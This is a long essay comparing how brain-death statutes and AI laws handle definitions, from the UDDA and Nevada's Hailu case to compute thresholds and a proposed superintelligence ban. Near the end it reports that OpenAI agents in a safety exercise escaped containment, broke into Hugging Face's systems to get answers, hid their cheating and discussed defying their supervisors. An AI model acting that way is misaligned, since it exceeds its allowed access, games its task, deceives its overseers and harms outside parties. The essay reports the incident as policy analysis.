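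Capron's counterexample was a Virginia lawsuit over a 1968 heart transplant. Surgeons had applied roughly the Harvard criteria to an accident victim and then taken his heart. His brother sued, claiming among other things that the man had not been dead. The judge at first refused to adopt the brain definition. He later read the jury the old definition from *Black's Law Dictionary* but let them consider all the medical testimony. They found for the surgeons, and nobody could tell which definition they had used.

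Capron thought that leaving doctors to redefine death on their own was unfair to them, since only the brave would act on a definition that might bring a criminal charge or a million-dollar judgment. He thought it was also unfair to patients, because doctors might declare some people dead who were still alive under the definition that the law and the public accepted. He wanted any change to that definition to come through public debate and official action.

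That left a choice between courts and legislatures. A court has to wait for a suitable case, usually hears only the experts whom the two sides bring, and has no staff to investigate further. According to *Death, Definition and Determination of*, an encyclopedia entry on the legal history, a judge may accept whatever those experts said without questioning it. A legislature can hold public hearings and set the rule in advance. The President's Commission accepted this reasoning in 1981, though it warned that legislatures can draft badly, especially on technical subjects. It added that the line between life and death affects inheritance, taxes, criminal charges and mourning. Doctors can explain what a patient without brain function has lost, but their training gives them no special authority to decide for everyone else that such a patient is dead.

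### Why the statute should stay at the middle level

Capron and Kass placed the statute at the second of their four levels, the general physiological standard. A concept such as the loss of personhood or the departure of a vital principle gives a doctor at the bedside little practical help, and it would draw legislators into disputes that philosophers have not settled.

The President's Commission thought the law did not need a new concept of death, since brain tests only gave doctors another way to detect the same event. People who think death is the end of the organism as a whole and people who think it is the permanent loss of consciousness can both accept that a patient with no brain function at all is dead.

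Legislators might well agree on tests, but the agreement would not last. Doctors revised the Harvard criteria repeatedly between 1968 and 1981, and a statute that contained them would have needed amending each time. It might also have discouraged work on faster or more accurate tests that the law did not recognise. The task force kept the law and the tests separate in its own publications, with the legal proposal in a law review and a report on the tests, *Refinements in Criteria for the Determination of Death* (1972), in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

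The middle level still involves a choice of values, because a legislature could pick the loss of all brain functions or, for example, the loss of the ability to respond and communicate. Capron and Kass wanted the public to make that choice. Doctors and judges would have to interpret the statute, but it could "restrict the compass within which they make their choices".

Several drafting principles accompanied this. A statute should concern the death of a human being, not of cells or organs. It should treat death as one event that doctors can detect in two ways, and change the old law only as much as the ventilator made necessary. The same rule should apply to everyone and for every legal purpose. If lawmakers needed a different trigger for some purpose, they could create a separate legal status under another name. The wording should be exact enough to guide doctors without depending on the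 equipment of the day.

### "Accepted medical standards"

The drafters of the UDDA had four phrases to choose from: "ordinary standards of medical practice" (Capron and Kass), "usual and customary standards" (the lawyers' association), "reasonable medical standards" (the 1978 uniform act) and "accepted medical standards" (the doctors' association). The President's Commission thought that all of these except "reasonable" meant the same thing. Under a reasonableness standard, a lay jury could decide after the fact that a test used throughout the profession was unreasonable, and a doctor who had followed it in good faith could be liable.

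"Accepted" avoids this by referring to what the profession actually does. A test qualifies if a substantial and reputable body of doctors accepts it as safe and effective, even if some doctors disagree. A doctor's private method would not qualify, and neither would an experimental test on its own. To show what the phrase covered in 1981, the Commission brought together neurologists, neurosurgeons, paediatricians and other specialists to write guidelines. It printed the guidelines as an appendix but did not formally adopt them, so they had the specialists' authority but not the government's.

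The Washington Supreme Court had already applied this division of labour in 1980, in a case about a five-year-old boy, Matthew Bowman. It adopted the new uniform text as state law and left the choice of diagnostic tests to the medical profession. Idaho's legislature defined accepted standards as the usual and customary procedures "of the community", so two hospitals in different towns could in principle use different tests.

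### What the design achieved

Nearly all American states take their legal standard for brain death from the UDDA, according to *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024). But according to *Death, Definition and Determination of*, only somewhat more than half of the jurisdictions have the UDDA itself, and almost all the rest have a similar statute. In 1981, Canada's Law Reform Commission proposed a comparable division between a legal criterion and medical tests. Its text, reproduced in the BCCLA's *The Canadian Law Reform Commission's Definition of Death*, would have allowed any test recognised by "the ordinary standards of current medical practice".

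The tests also changed without new legislation, as Capron and Kass had intended. The specialists' 1981 guidelines became the basis for the methods most American hospitals use, and another group of doctors later added guidance on children.

Wide adoption is weaker evidence for the design than it may seem, because the organisations behind the rival models had agreed on one text, which removed the main obstacle to passing it, and the new rule affected few people. Thumma and colleagues put brain death at less than 0.5 per cent of American deaths and about 2 per cent of deaths in hospital. Britain had no statute and relied on professional codes of practice, which its courts accepted. The design also makes only the tests flexible. Thumma and colleagues led an attempt to revise the UDDA itself, which the Uniform Law Commission paused because the participants could not find a broadly acceptable text.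 They observe that revising an existing statute raises different difficulties from drafting one where little law exists.

### Choices of value inside the tests

Critics argue that delegating the tests to experts hides moral choices inside technical guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ethical norms partly guide how doctors validate their tests, chiefly the norm of minimising false positives, where doctors declare a living patient dead. But that norm doesn't settle how much risk of error is acceptable. Suppose a professional body cut the interval between the two examinations from 24 hours to six. Families would have a shorter wait, intensive care beds would become free sooner, and more organs would remain usable, but the risk of a mistake might rise slightly. Researchers could estimate each of these effects, but no study could establish how much extra risk a usable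 kidney is worth. If a committee of neurologists decides this in a guideline, the public may never learn that the committee made a moral choice.

Defenders can reply that the statute limits what the experts may do. No guideline can lawfully classify a patient in a persistent vegetative state as dead while the law requires the loss of all functions of the entire brain. Within that limit, the President's Commission regarded the certainty of a diagnosis as an empirical question about whether patients who meet the tests ever regain lost functions. A legislature can still override a test it dislikes.

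This is a good answer to the fear that doctors might quietly redefine death, but a weaker one for choices as small as the length of a waiting period. It also holds only if the tests show what the statute requires, and critics dispute that they do. The Commission had itself removed one outside check by preferring "accepted" to "reasonable", which prevented juries from second-guessing a practice that the profession had approved.

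### The same design for AI

The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, describes a similar arrangement for American AI law, in which Congress would write a general definition and an agency would issue a more detailed one and update it. Passing a statute takes a lot of time and effort, but a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. An agency usually knows more about the technology and can act sooner.

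President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came close to this design, with a criterion in words and an official body to choose the tests. It described a class of models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to create biological or chemical weapons. The order told the Department of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting duties and to update them regularly. Until the department did so, the duties would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

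California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have delegated much less. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations in the definition, but it could not have replaced the count with a test of abilities. SB 53, the law that California did pass, provides for an annual reassessment. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. The EU also relies on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

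Delegating to an agency raises legal problems that the UDDA avoided by deferring to a profession. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them, which can take months or years. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts also no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a 2010 Department of Energy decision that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing for a limit of 1 horsepower, and the court deferred to the department. A court today would be more likely to decide for itself what "small" means, and it could do the same with "frontier" in an AI law.

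Congress can avoid this by expressly telling an agency to define the term, but it must then decide how much freedom to give the agency. If the agency may adjust only an operation count, it can do nothing about a dangerous model that needs little computation. Very broad power would let unelected officials decide which models to regulate, and courts might object under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that a regulator could keep the criteria for models up to date even if it had the power, and proposes instead regulating the large companies that develop the models.

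### Who would set the tests

When the UDDA referred doctors to accepted medical standards, those standards already existed and were supported by more than a decade of follow-up and autopsies. For AI, developers, independent evaluators or government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could take the medical profession's role.

Evaluators share some methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. Evaluators then measure how much the model raises the success rate. But developers write their own capability thresholds. If a statute deferred to those thresholds, companies would choose the criterion as well as the tests, and Capron and Kass reserved the criterion for the legislature.

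Tests of AI also become obsolete quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Since about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, there was little room left for improvement, and companies stopped reporting the results. This is a strong reason to keep any particular benchmark out of a statute. It also makes an accepted practice harder to establish, because evaluators have to keep replacing their tests while the models change too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent evaluator, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

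In late 2026, several people were trying to agree on measures for slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

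In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which uses of computing power count as improving AI, so that a law or voluntary agreement could restrict them. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would apply largely the same way, even when companies had an incentive to relabel their work. They said openly that they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Doctors who test for brain death have the opposite preference, and would rather treat a dead patient as alive than declare a living patient dead. Both preferences are defensible, but each is a judgement about which mistake is worse.

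If a statute required "accepted evaluation standards" in December 2026, a court would therefore have little to apply beyond the companies' own methods. A legislature could appoint specialists to write the first guidelines, as the President's Commission did. But the doctors who wrote the 1981 guidelines were mostly recording what their profession already accepted, whereas AI specialists would first have to agree on what to write.

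## The case for writing the test or the number into the law

A legislature that finds no accepted practice to defer to can write its own test into the statute by naming a medical procedure, a guideline or a number of computing operations. Doctors or AI developers then know before they act whether they are within the law. If a dispute reaches court, the judge only has to decide whether they followed the listed steps, and need not choose between rival experts. Officials and companies also have less room to reinterpret the rule to suit themselves.

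Capron and Kass warned that a statute that specified tests would soon be out of date. But if the statute leaves them out, someone still has to decide which tests the profession has accepted. Nevada's courts struggled with that question in 2015 while a young woman was on a ventilator for months.

### The case of Aden Hailu

Pickering (2015) wrote for the Nevada Supreme Court in *Guardianship of the Person and Estate of Aden Hailu* that Hailu, a 20-year-old university student, went to St. Mary's Regional Medical Center with abdominal pain on 1 April 2015. Surgeons opened her abdomen to look for the cause and removed her appendix. During the operation her blood pressure was low and her brain did not get enough oxygen, and she never woke up.

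Three EEGs in the first half of April all showed brain activity. On 13 April the hospital's director of neurology, Aaron Heide, saw her chew on the ventilator tube and move her arms when stimulated. He concluded that she was not brain-dead but was declining rapidly. By the next day those signs had gone. On 28 May doctors took her off the ventilator for ten minutes and she did not breathe. The hospital considered brain death "unequivocally" confirmed and told her father, Fanuel Gebreyes, that it would end life support, and he went to court.

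Heide testified that he had applied the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN) and that these were the accepted standard in Nevada. The guidelines require coma, no brainstem reflexes and no attempt to breathe. Doctors need an EEG or another test only when they cannot complete the examination or the breathing test. Brian Callister, an internist who testified for the father, conceded that Hailu met the guidelines. But he pointed to her slow, abnormal brainwaves in April and the good condition of the rest of her body, and called her chance of waking "a long shot" that was still above zero. The trial judge found that the doctors had followed the guidelines and ruled for the hospital, but ordered it to continue life support during the appeal.

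In November 2015 the Nevada Supreme Court reversed that decision. The trial judge had asked only whether the doctors followed the guidelines, but the justices wanted to know whether the guidelines satisfied the statute. Nevada had enacted the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which requires courts to keep the law uniform among the states that adopted it, so the justices looked for a standard accepted across those states. As evidence of acceptance, the hospital had offered one witness's "yes" and a report from New Jersey's law revision commission, but the commission had written that the AAN guidelines were not uniformly accepted. Older court decisions mostly cited the Harvard criteria, which use a flat EEG as confirmation.

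The court did not want to tie doctors to a list from 1968 either. It sent the case back for expert evidence on whether the AAN guidelines were "accepted medical standards" in the states with the Act, and whether they measured the loss of "all functions" of the entire brain. Hailu's heart stopped in January 2016, before the lower court had settled either question.

A more precise statute would have shortened this dispute, whichever test it named. If Nevada law had required a flat EEG, the hospital would have had to record a fourth one and abide by the result. If it had named the AAN guidelines, Hailu would have been legally dead from the end of May, at least by the hospital's account of its tests. The justices noticed the missing EEG and asked the hospital's lawyer why doctors had recorded three if they thought the test unnecessary. The lawyer answered, "I don't know." A quick resolution can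 still be wrong, though, and the outcome of Hailu's case would have depended on which test the legislature chose.

### Nevada names its guidelines

The ruling worried doctors outside Nevada because hospitals in other states relied on the same guidelines under laws containing the same phrase. In Relias Media's *Controversy Persists as States, Courts 'Question, Push Back, and Challenge' Brain Death*, law professor Thaddeus Mason Pope said the ruling could have been "very problematic" for later declarations of brain death.

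Nevada's legislators responded quickly. Plural Policy's *AB 424* (2017) records that the state senate passed the bill 21 to 0 and that the governor signed it on 2 June 2017. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 424* (2017) requires doctors to determine brain death under one of two documents, identified by title and date: the AAN's 2010 guideline for adults, and a 2012 guideline for infants and children from the Pediatric Section of the Society of Critical Care Medicine. Each reference also covers "any subsequent revisions" that the organisation approves. For deaths by loss of circulation and breathing, the legislators kept the phrase "accepted medical standards".

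They also deleted the clause about uniformity among the states, on which the Supreme Court had relied. A Nevada court no longer has to survey other states' practice to learn which tests count. The act makes the determination a clinical decision that does not need the family's consent, so a relative cannot prevent a declaration by refusing the tests. But the legislators left "all functions of the person's entire brain" unchanged, so they answered only the first of the court's two questions.

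The AAN endorsed legislation on the Nevada model in its official position, *Brain death, the determination of brain death, and member guidance* (Russell, Epstein and colleagues, 2019). It argued that vague state laws and inconsistent hospital protocols had led courts to differ in a few prominent cases, and that this weakened doctors' authority and public trust. The AAN had an interest in the Nevada law, which names the AAN's own guideline. But its complaint about inconsistency was fair, because the New Jersey report in the Hailu case had also found great variety among American hospitals.

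Naming a test in the law does not guarantee that doctors carry it out correctly. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) cites research in which doctors skipped or misread required parts of the examination. Some states try to deal with this by specifying who may examine the patient. Florida, New Jersey and Virginia require a physician in neurology or critical care, according to the same paper. But a precise law makes errors easier to prove, because a lawyer can compare the patient's chart with the list of required steps.

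### When the guidelines changed

The first real test of Nevada's method came in October 2023, when the American Academy of Neurology's *New Guidance Issued on the Determination of Brain Death* announced a single guideline for adults and children, which the academy wrote with three other medical societies. According to MDedge's *New guidelines determining brain death released*, the new guideline replaced the earlier ones for both groups. It requires one examination for adults, and two examinations and two breathing tests, 12 hours apart, for children.

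Nevada's legislators did not have to vote again because the statute covers later revisions. The current provision, the Nevada Legislature's *NRS 451.007*, still gives the old titles. If the legislators had named only the 2010 text, doctors would now have to follow a document that its publisher had withdrawn. Elsewhere, organisations had to update their rules one by one. In April 2026 the Indiana State Medical Association reported in *New definition of brain death adopted* that it had repealed its outdated policies and adopted the 2023 guideline, two and a half years after the guideline was published.

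The new guideline fit less smoothly with Nevada's definition of death. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that it replaced "irreversible" loss of function with "permanent" loss, meaning that the function will not return by itself and doctors will not try to restore it. Nevada's statute still says "irreversible", so a doctor there can follow the guideline that the law prescribes and still face a claim that the patient did not meet the law's definition of death. American Thinker's *Doctors Change Brain Death Guidelines* (2023), an opinion piece hostile to the change, claimed that the new guideline complied with state law only in Nevada. Even this overstated the guideline's compliance, since Nevada had adopted the tests in advance without changing the criterion they were supposed to satisfy.

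Lawmakers who name a document must therefore decide whether to include later editions. The law will become outdated if they don't, but including them lets a private association change the law's effect without a vote. The wording can also cause smaller problems. For children, Nevada accepts revisions approved by the *Pediatric Section* of the critical care society, so a lawyer could ask whether a joint guideline from the whole society qualifies.

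### Procedures in India and Israel

India put much of the procedure into law. Its Transplantation of Human Organs Act of 1994 uses the brainstem criterion and requires a board of four doctors to certify the death: the doctor in charge of the hospital, an independent specialist, a neurologist or neurosurgeon, and the doctor treating the patient. The official form lists the reflexes they must check and the breathing test. The doctors do all the tests twice, at least six hours apart, and all four sign.

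These requirements make it hard for one doctor, or a surgeon who wants an organ, to hurry a declaration. But many hospitals lack the staff to meet them. Parliament amended the act in 2011 so that a surgeon, physician, anaesthetist or intensive care specialist could stand in when no neurologist was available. A professional body could have made the same change in a guideline. Because the procedure is part of a transplant law, Indian doctors have often been unsure whether it allows them to turn off the ventilator of a patient who will not be a donor.

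Israel's Brain-Respiratory Death Act of 2008 deals with distrust by requiring evidence from a machine. Two doctors with special accreditation must make the determination, and neither may be treating the patient or involved in transplants. They must show that the patient cannot breathe unaided and confirm the loss of brain function with an instrument, for example by measuring blood flow to the brain. American guidelines call for such tests only when doctors cannot complete the bedside examination. Israel made them compulsory partly because religious authorities wanted proof that did not rest on a doctor's judgement alone. As a result, a hospital without the equipment or an accredited doctor cannot declare brain death, even when the bedside signs are clear.

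### The defence of a number for AI

A statute could set a threshold for the computation used to train an AI model, although AI has no equivalent of the bedside examination for brain death. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the fullest early defence of this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They valued the measure because it roughly tracks capability, is available before training, and can in principle be checked by outsiders, for instance through the company that rents out the chips. A developer can also make a model underperform on an exam without making it less capable, whereas cutting the computation used to train it usually does make it less capable.

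Heim and Koessler proposed the number as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, though they did not think it could show that a model was dangerous. Evaluations of a model's abilities would then help determine which precautions it needs. This limits the harm if the threshold is set too low, because the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some paperwork and testing. If the threshold is set too high, a dangerous model below it may get no official attention at all.

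Two months later, the AI researcher Sara Hooker criticized the use of compute as a filter in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number is likely to miss dangerous models. This is a good reason not to use compute as the only filter. It is a weaker objection to a law like the European Union's, which also lets officials apply it to models below the threshold.

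Some proposals instead use the number to ban training runs. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building it prematurely. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper figure is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. The institute set it low because it did not want to rely on anyone recognising a dangerous model in time.

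A ban that starts at a low number of operations would also stop many harmless models. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, which a count of operations doesn't measure. But such a ban has a practical advantage over one that describes "superintelligence" in words, because inspectors from rival countries could count chips and running time without first agreeing on what superintelligence means.

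### When precision is worth its cost

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), a work of legal economics, offers a way to decide how precise a law should be. It distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide this for a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create because somebody has to find out in advance where the line should be, while standards usually take more work to use because drivers, police and judges have to work out the answer each time.

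The number of cases therefore matters. In simplified form, a rule is the cheaper choice when

*number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule*

where the saving per case is the difference between applying the standard and applying the rule. If working out a good rule costs $10 million more than passing a standard, and the rule saves $10,000 each time someone uses it, it pays for itself after 1,000 cases.

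Brain death easily reaches such numbers. According to *Etiology- and age-specific timing of death by neurologic criteria evaluation and declaration*, German hospitals reported 6,701 cases to the national organ procurement organisation in five years, about 1,340 a year. The United States has roughly three million deaths a year, so Thumma and colleagues' estimate of less than 0.5 per cent implies fewer than 15,000 cases. Frontier models are much rarer. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, and about two a month were added during 2024. Even if that rate has since quadrupled, it would be about 100 a year, less than a tenth of the German figure for brain death.

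If only the frequency of cases is considered, Kaplow's argument supports detailed tests for death and a broader standard for AI. The hypothetical $10 million rule would pay for itself in about nine months at 1,340 cases a year, but would take 40 years at 25 models a year. The argument also helps to explain what happened under the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Legislators wrote a standard for the tests, and doctors' associations wrote the rules because doctors could not work out the standard's meaning anew for every patient.

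But the saving per case is probably far larger for AI. Deciding whether a model is dangerous can take specialists weeks, and a company may then dispute their answer in court. If a clear rule saved $1 million per model, it would pay for itself after ten models, in under five months at the same rate. These sums are invented, but they show that a rule can be worth its cost even when it covers few cases. A threshold like 10^26 looks cheap to write only because lawmakers can pick a round figure without doing the expensive work of finding out whether the models above it are the dangerous ones.

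Kaplow also distinguishes precision from simplicity. A rule can be as simple as one number or as detailed as the Harvard committee's instructions for an EEG. Much of the criticism of compute thresholds is that they are too simple. Lawmakers could respond with a more detailed rule, such as a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, and still keep the advantage of settling the line in advance.

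### Deterrence in rare cases

Defenders of precise rules can also reply that counting cases ignores the law's main purpose, which is to influence what people do beforehand. Kaplow himself argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them than with a standard whose content is decided only after they act. A company deciding whether to start a training run needs to know how the law applies, even if it is the only company facing that decision. If the result could be a catastrophe, a judge's later explanation of what "dangerous" meant would come too late to prevent it. An ambitious company can also interpret a vague standard in its own favour, knowing that a regulator would need months to prove it wrong.

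The reply is strongest for irreversible harms, but it does not show that the clarity has to come from a number in a statute. Frontier developers are few and rich, and can afford to ask before they act. A law could require them to get an official decision on each new model before training or release, so they would know in advance whether it was allowed, even under a broad standard. That would work only if officials could judge models well and quickly, and resist pressure to approve them.

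A clear threshold also lets companies stop just short of it. Under California's law, a developer could plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations and stay outside the definition, though the model would be almost the same as one just above it. This is tolerable when the threshold only determines who has to publish a safety framework. It is more dangerous in a ban, because companies would have good reason to train right up to the limit, and the limit would have to be low enough that even those models were safe.

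## The case for defining what matters itself: consciousness, AGI, superintelligence

A law that limits the number of operations used to train an AI uses that number as a proxy for what the law's supporters fear. A law could instead name the feared thing directly. Some AI proposals do this with the terms "superintelligence", roughly AI that is far more capable than people, or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Supporters of the higher-brain criterion for death took the same approach in the 1970s. They argued that death matters because it ends a conscious life, so the law should define it as the irreversible loss of the capacity for consciousness.

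### The higher-brain argument

The argument starts from the question of what dies. Defenders of the whole-brain criterion usually answer that it is a human organism, while higher-brain philosophers answer that it is a being who can be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a being can be conscious, in this sense, if its brain has the equipment that makes any experience possible, including dreams. Someone in a dreamless sleep or a reversible coma still has that equipment and so counts as alive.

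If surgeons kept a severed head awake on one machine and the headless body's heart beating on another, most people would say that the patient had survived as the head and would die when the head did, whatever happened to the body. (In the 1960s and 1970s, surgeons did keep isolated monkey brains and transplanted monkey heads working for a time.) This example supports the higher-brain view at least as well as the whole-brain criterion, since the head seems to be the patient mainly because it is awake. Defenders of the whole-brain criterion use the example too, because it suggests that a person goes where the brain goes.

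Michael Green and Daniel Wikler argued in 1980 that a patient stops existing when the brain can no longer support that patient's mental life, and that the body left behind is alive but is no longer the patient. Jeff McMahan argued in 2002 that each of us is an "embodied mind", meaning a brain, or part of one, that can produce consciousness, and that this mind can end years before the organism does. John Lizza holds that any human being with some capacity for consciousness, however reduced, is a person. Other supporters of the view, such as Tristram Engelhardt and Lynne Rudder Baker, require more, including reason and an awareness of oneself over time. Unlike Lizza's version, this stricter one raises the question of whether someone with advanced dementia is still alive.

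Robert Veatch reached the same criterion through ethics. He argued that when people ask whether a patient is dead, they want to know whether to begin "death behaviors" such as stopping treatment, mourning, burying the body and passing on the property. He considered this a moral question and thought the answer depended on whether a being with full moral standing was still there. Critics reply that gnats and clover also die, and that nobody needs ethics to establish it. Lizza and others answer that biologists make value judgements too, for instance when they choose what to count as an organism. Even if they are right that every criterion involves a choice of values, it doesn't follow that consciousness is the right criterion.

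### Why no country adopted it

The higher-brain criterion has had broad support among philosophers and bioethicists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not the law anywhere and that no validated test for it exists. Research since 2006 has made it much harder to believe, as some supporters once did, that doctors can reliably identify patients who have lost consciousness for good.

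That year the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who met the diagnostic criteria for a vegetative state five months after a car crash. They put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then walking through the rooms of her house. Each instruction activated different areas of her brain, and the patterns matched those of healthy volunteers. She appeared to understand the requests and carry them out, though she could not move in response. Doctors now call this condition cognitive motor dissociation.

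In 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues published results for 241 patients with brain injuries who gave no visible response to commands, not all of whom had a diagnosis of vegetative state. Scans or EEGs showed that 60 of the 241, a quarter, were following instructions in their heads. The same methods detected a response in only 43 of 112 patients who could visibly follow commands. So although a positive result is good evidence of awareness, a negative result, which a higher-brain law would depend on, is weak evidence that awareness is absent.

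Neurologists have become more cautious about diagnosing the vegetative state. Guidance from 2018 recommended calling it "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome" and rejected "permanent vegetative state" as a category. Under a higher-brain law, a misdiagnosis could lead surgeons to remove the organs of someone who was aware of it. Few legislators would accept even a small chance of that for a definition that philosophers find more coherent.

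The argument has still had some influence. The existing tests for brain death let doctors be highly certain that consciousness is gone, and the British criterion includes the capacity for consciousness alongside breathing. In practice, a legislature that cares about consciousness can protect it with a stricter criterion that doctors can check. The drawback is that some patients who will never be conscious again count as alive.

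### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Superintelligence should be easier to test for than consciousness, because it can be judged by what a system does. But it is hard to say how much a system must do to qualify. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, tried to set that threshold in a bill announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

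The definition changed within those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary for the announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The text of the bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the bill adds the destruction of humanity. The summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as one form of disempowerment, but an effective propaganda campaign might undermine a government without disempowering anyone else.

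The wording in the summary would probably have covered AI models that were already on sale. The models of 2026 write software, solve mathematical problems, translate, and draft legal documents at least as well as most people, which is a broad range of tasks by any ordinary reading. "Match" is also a low bar for superintelligence, since a system that matches people is closer to what most researchers mean by AGI.

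Requiring a system to beat people in most domains sets a higher threshold, but it doesn't specify which people or how to count domains. A model might do better than the average adult at nearly every written task and still do worse than the best specialist at many of them. The count matters too. Suppose a model beats people at mathematics, programming and translation, but loses to them in four other domains, such as learning a job over several months. It wins in three of seven domains, which is fewer than half. If a prosecutor counts algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics separately, the same model wins in six of ten, and its developer may have committed a crime.

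Courts could narrow the definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the federal chemical weapons law against a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox. The statutory definition seemed to cover her chemicals, but the Supreme Court read it more narrowly, partly because people would not ordinarily call them chemical weapons. A judge might likewise decide that a good programming assistant is not what people mean by superintelligence. But a developer would learn this only at trial, and American criminal laws are supposed to give people fair notice of what is forbidden.

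### The list of warning signs

As well as superintelligence itself, the bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill lists six such characteristics and that a single one is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. One characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the capacity to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

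These are closer to a criterion than the definition of superintelligence is, because evaluators can look for each of them. They also cover today's models more clearly. The sponsors said in September that current models could hack into computers in this way and "automate research to build smarter AI". The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. As Reason observes, people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

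Examples of deception are just as easy to find. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers for their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

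Sanders and Casar could reply that a law that covers these systems is working as intended, because a ban that applies only once a system is undoubtedly superintelligent would start too late. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the same incident, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover, and argues that companies have broken their own promises to stop when safeguards fall behind.

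But this reply fits awkwardly with the rest of the bill. The pause covers models trained with 10^25 operations or more and is meant to end once the new department has staff and rules. Companies could then apply for a charter to build advanced AI. But the ban on precursors is permanent, so the department could approve only models with none of the six characteristics. If nearly every advanced model has at least one, there would be little left to charter. The sponsors' summary partly addresses this problem by having the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer might keep a model by removing its ability to hack, for instance. But it is hard to see how anyone could remove the ability to speed up AI research, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming and mathematics.

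Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped the technology would bring medical breakthroughs. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### An evaluation bill and a company charter

A law can also use the word "superintelligence" without banning anything that meets the definition. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025, and the bill went to the Senate commerce committee. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a programme at the Department of Energy that would test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply.

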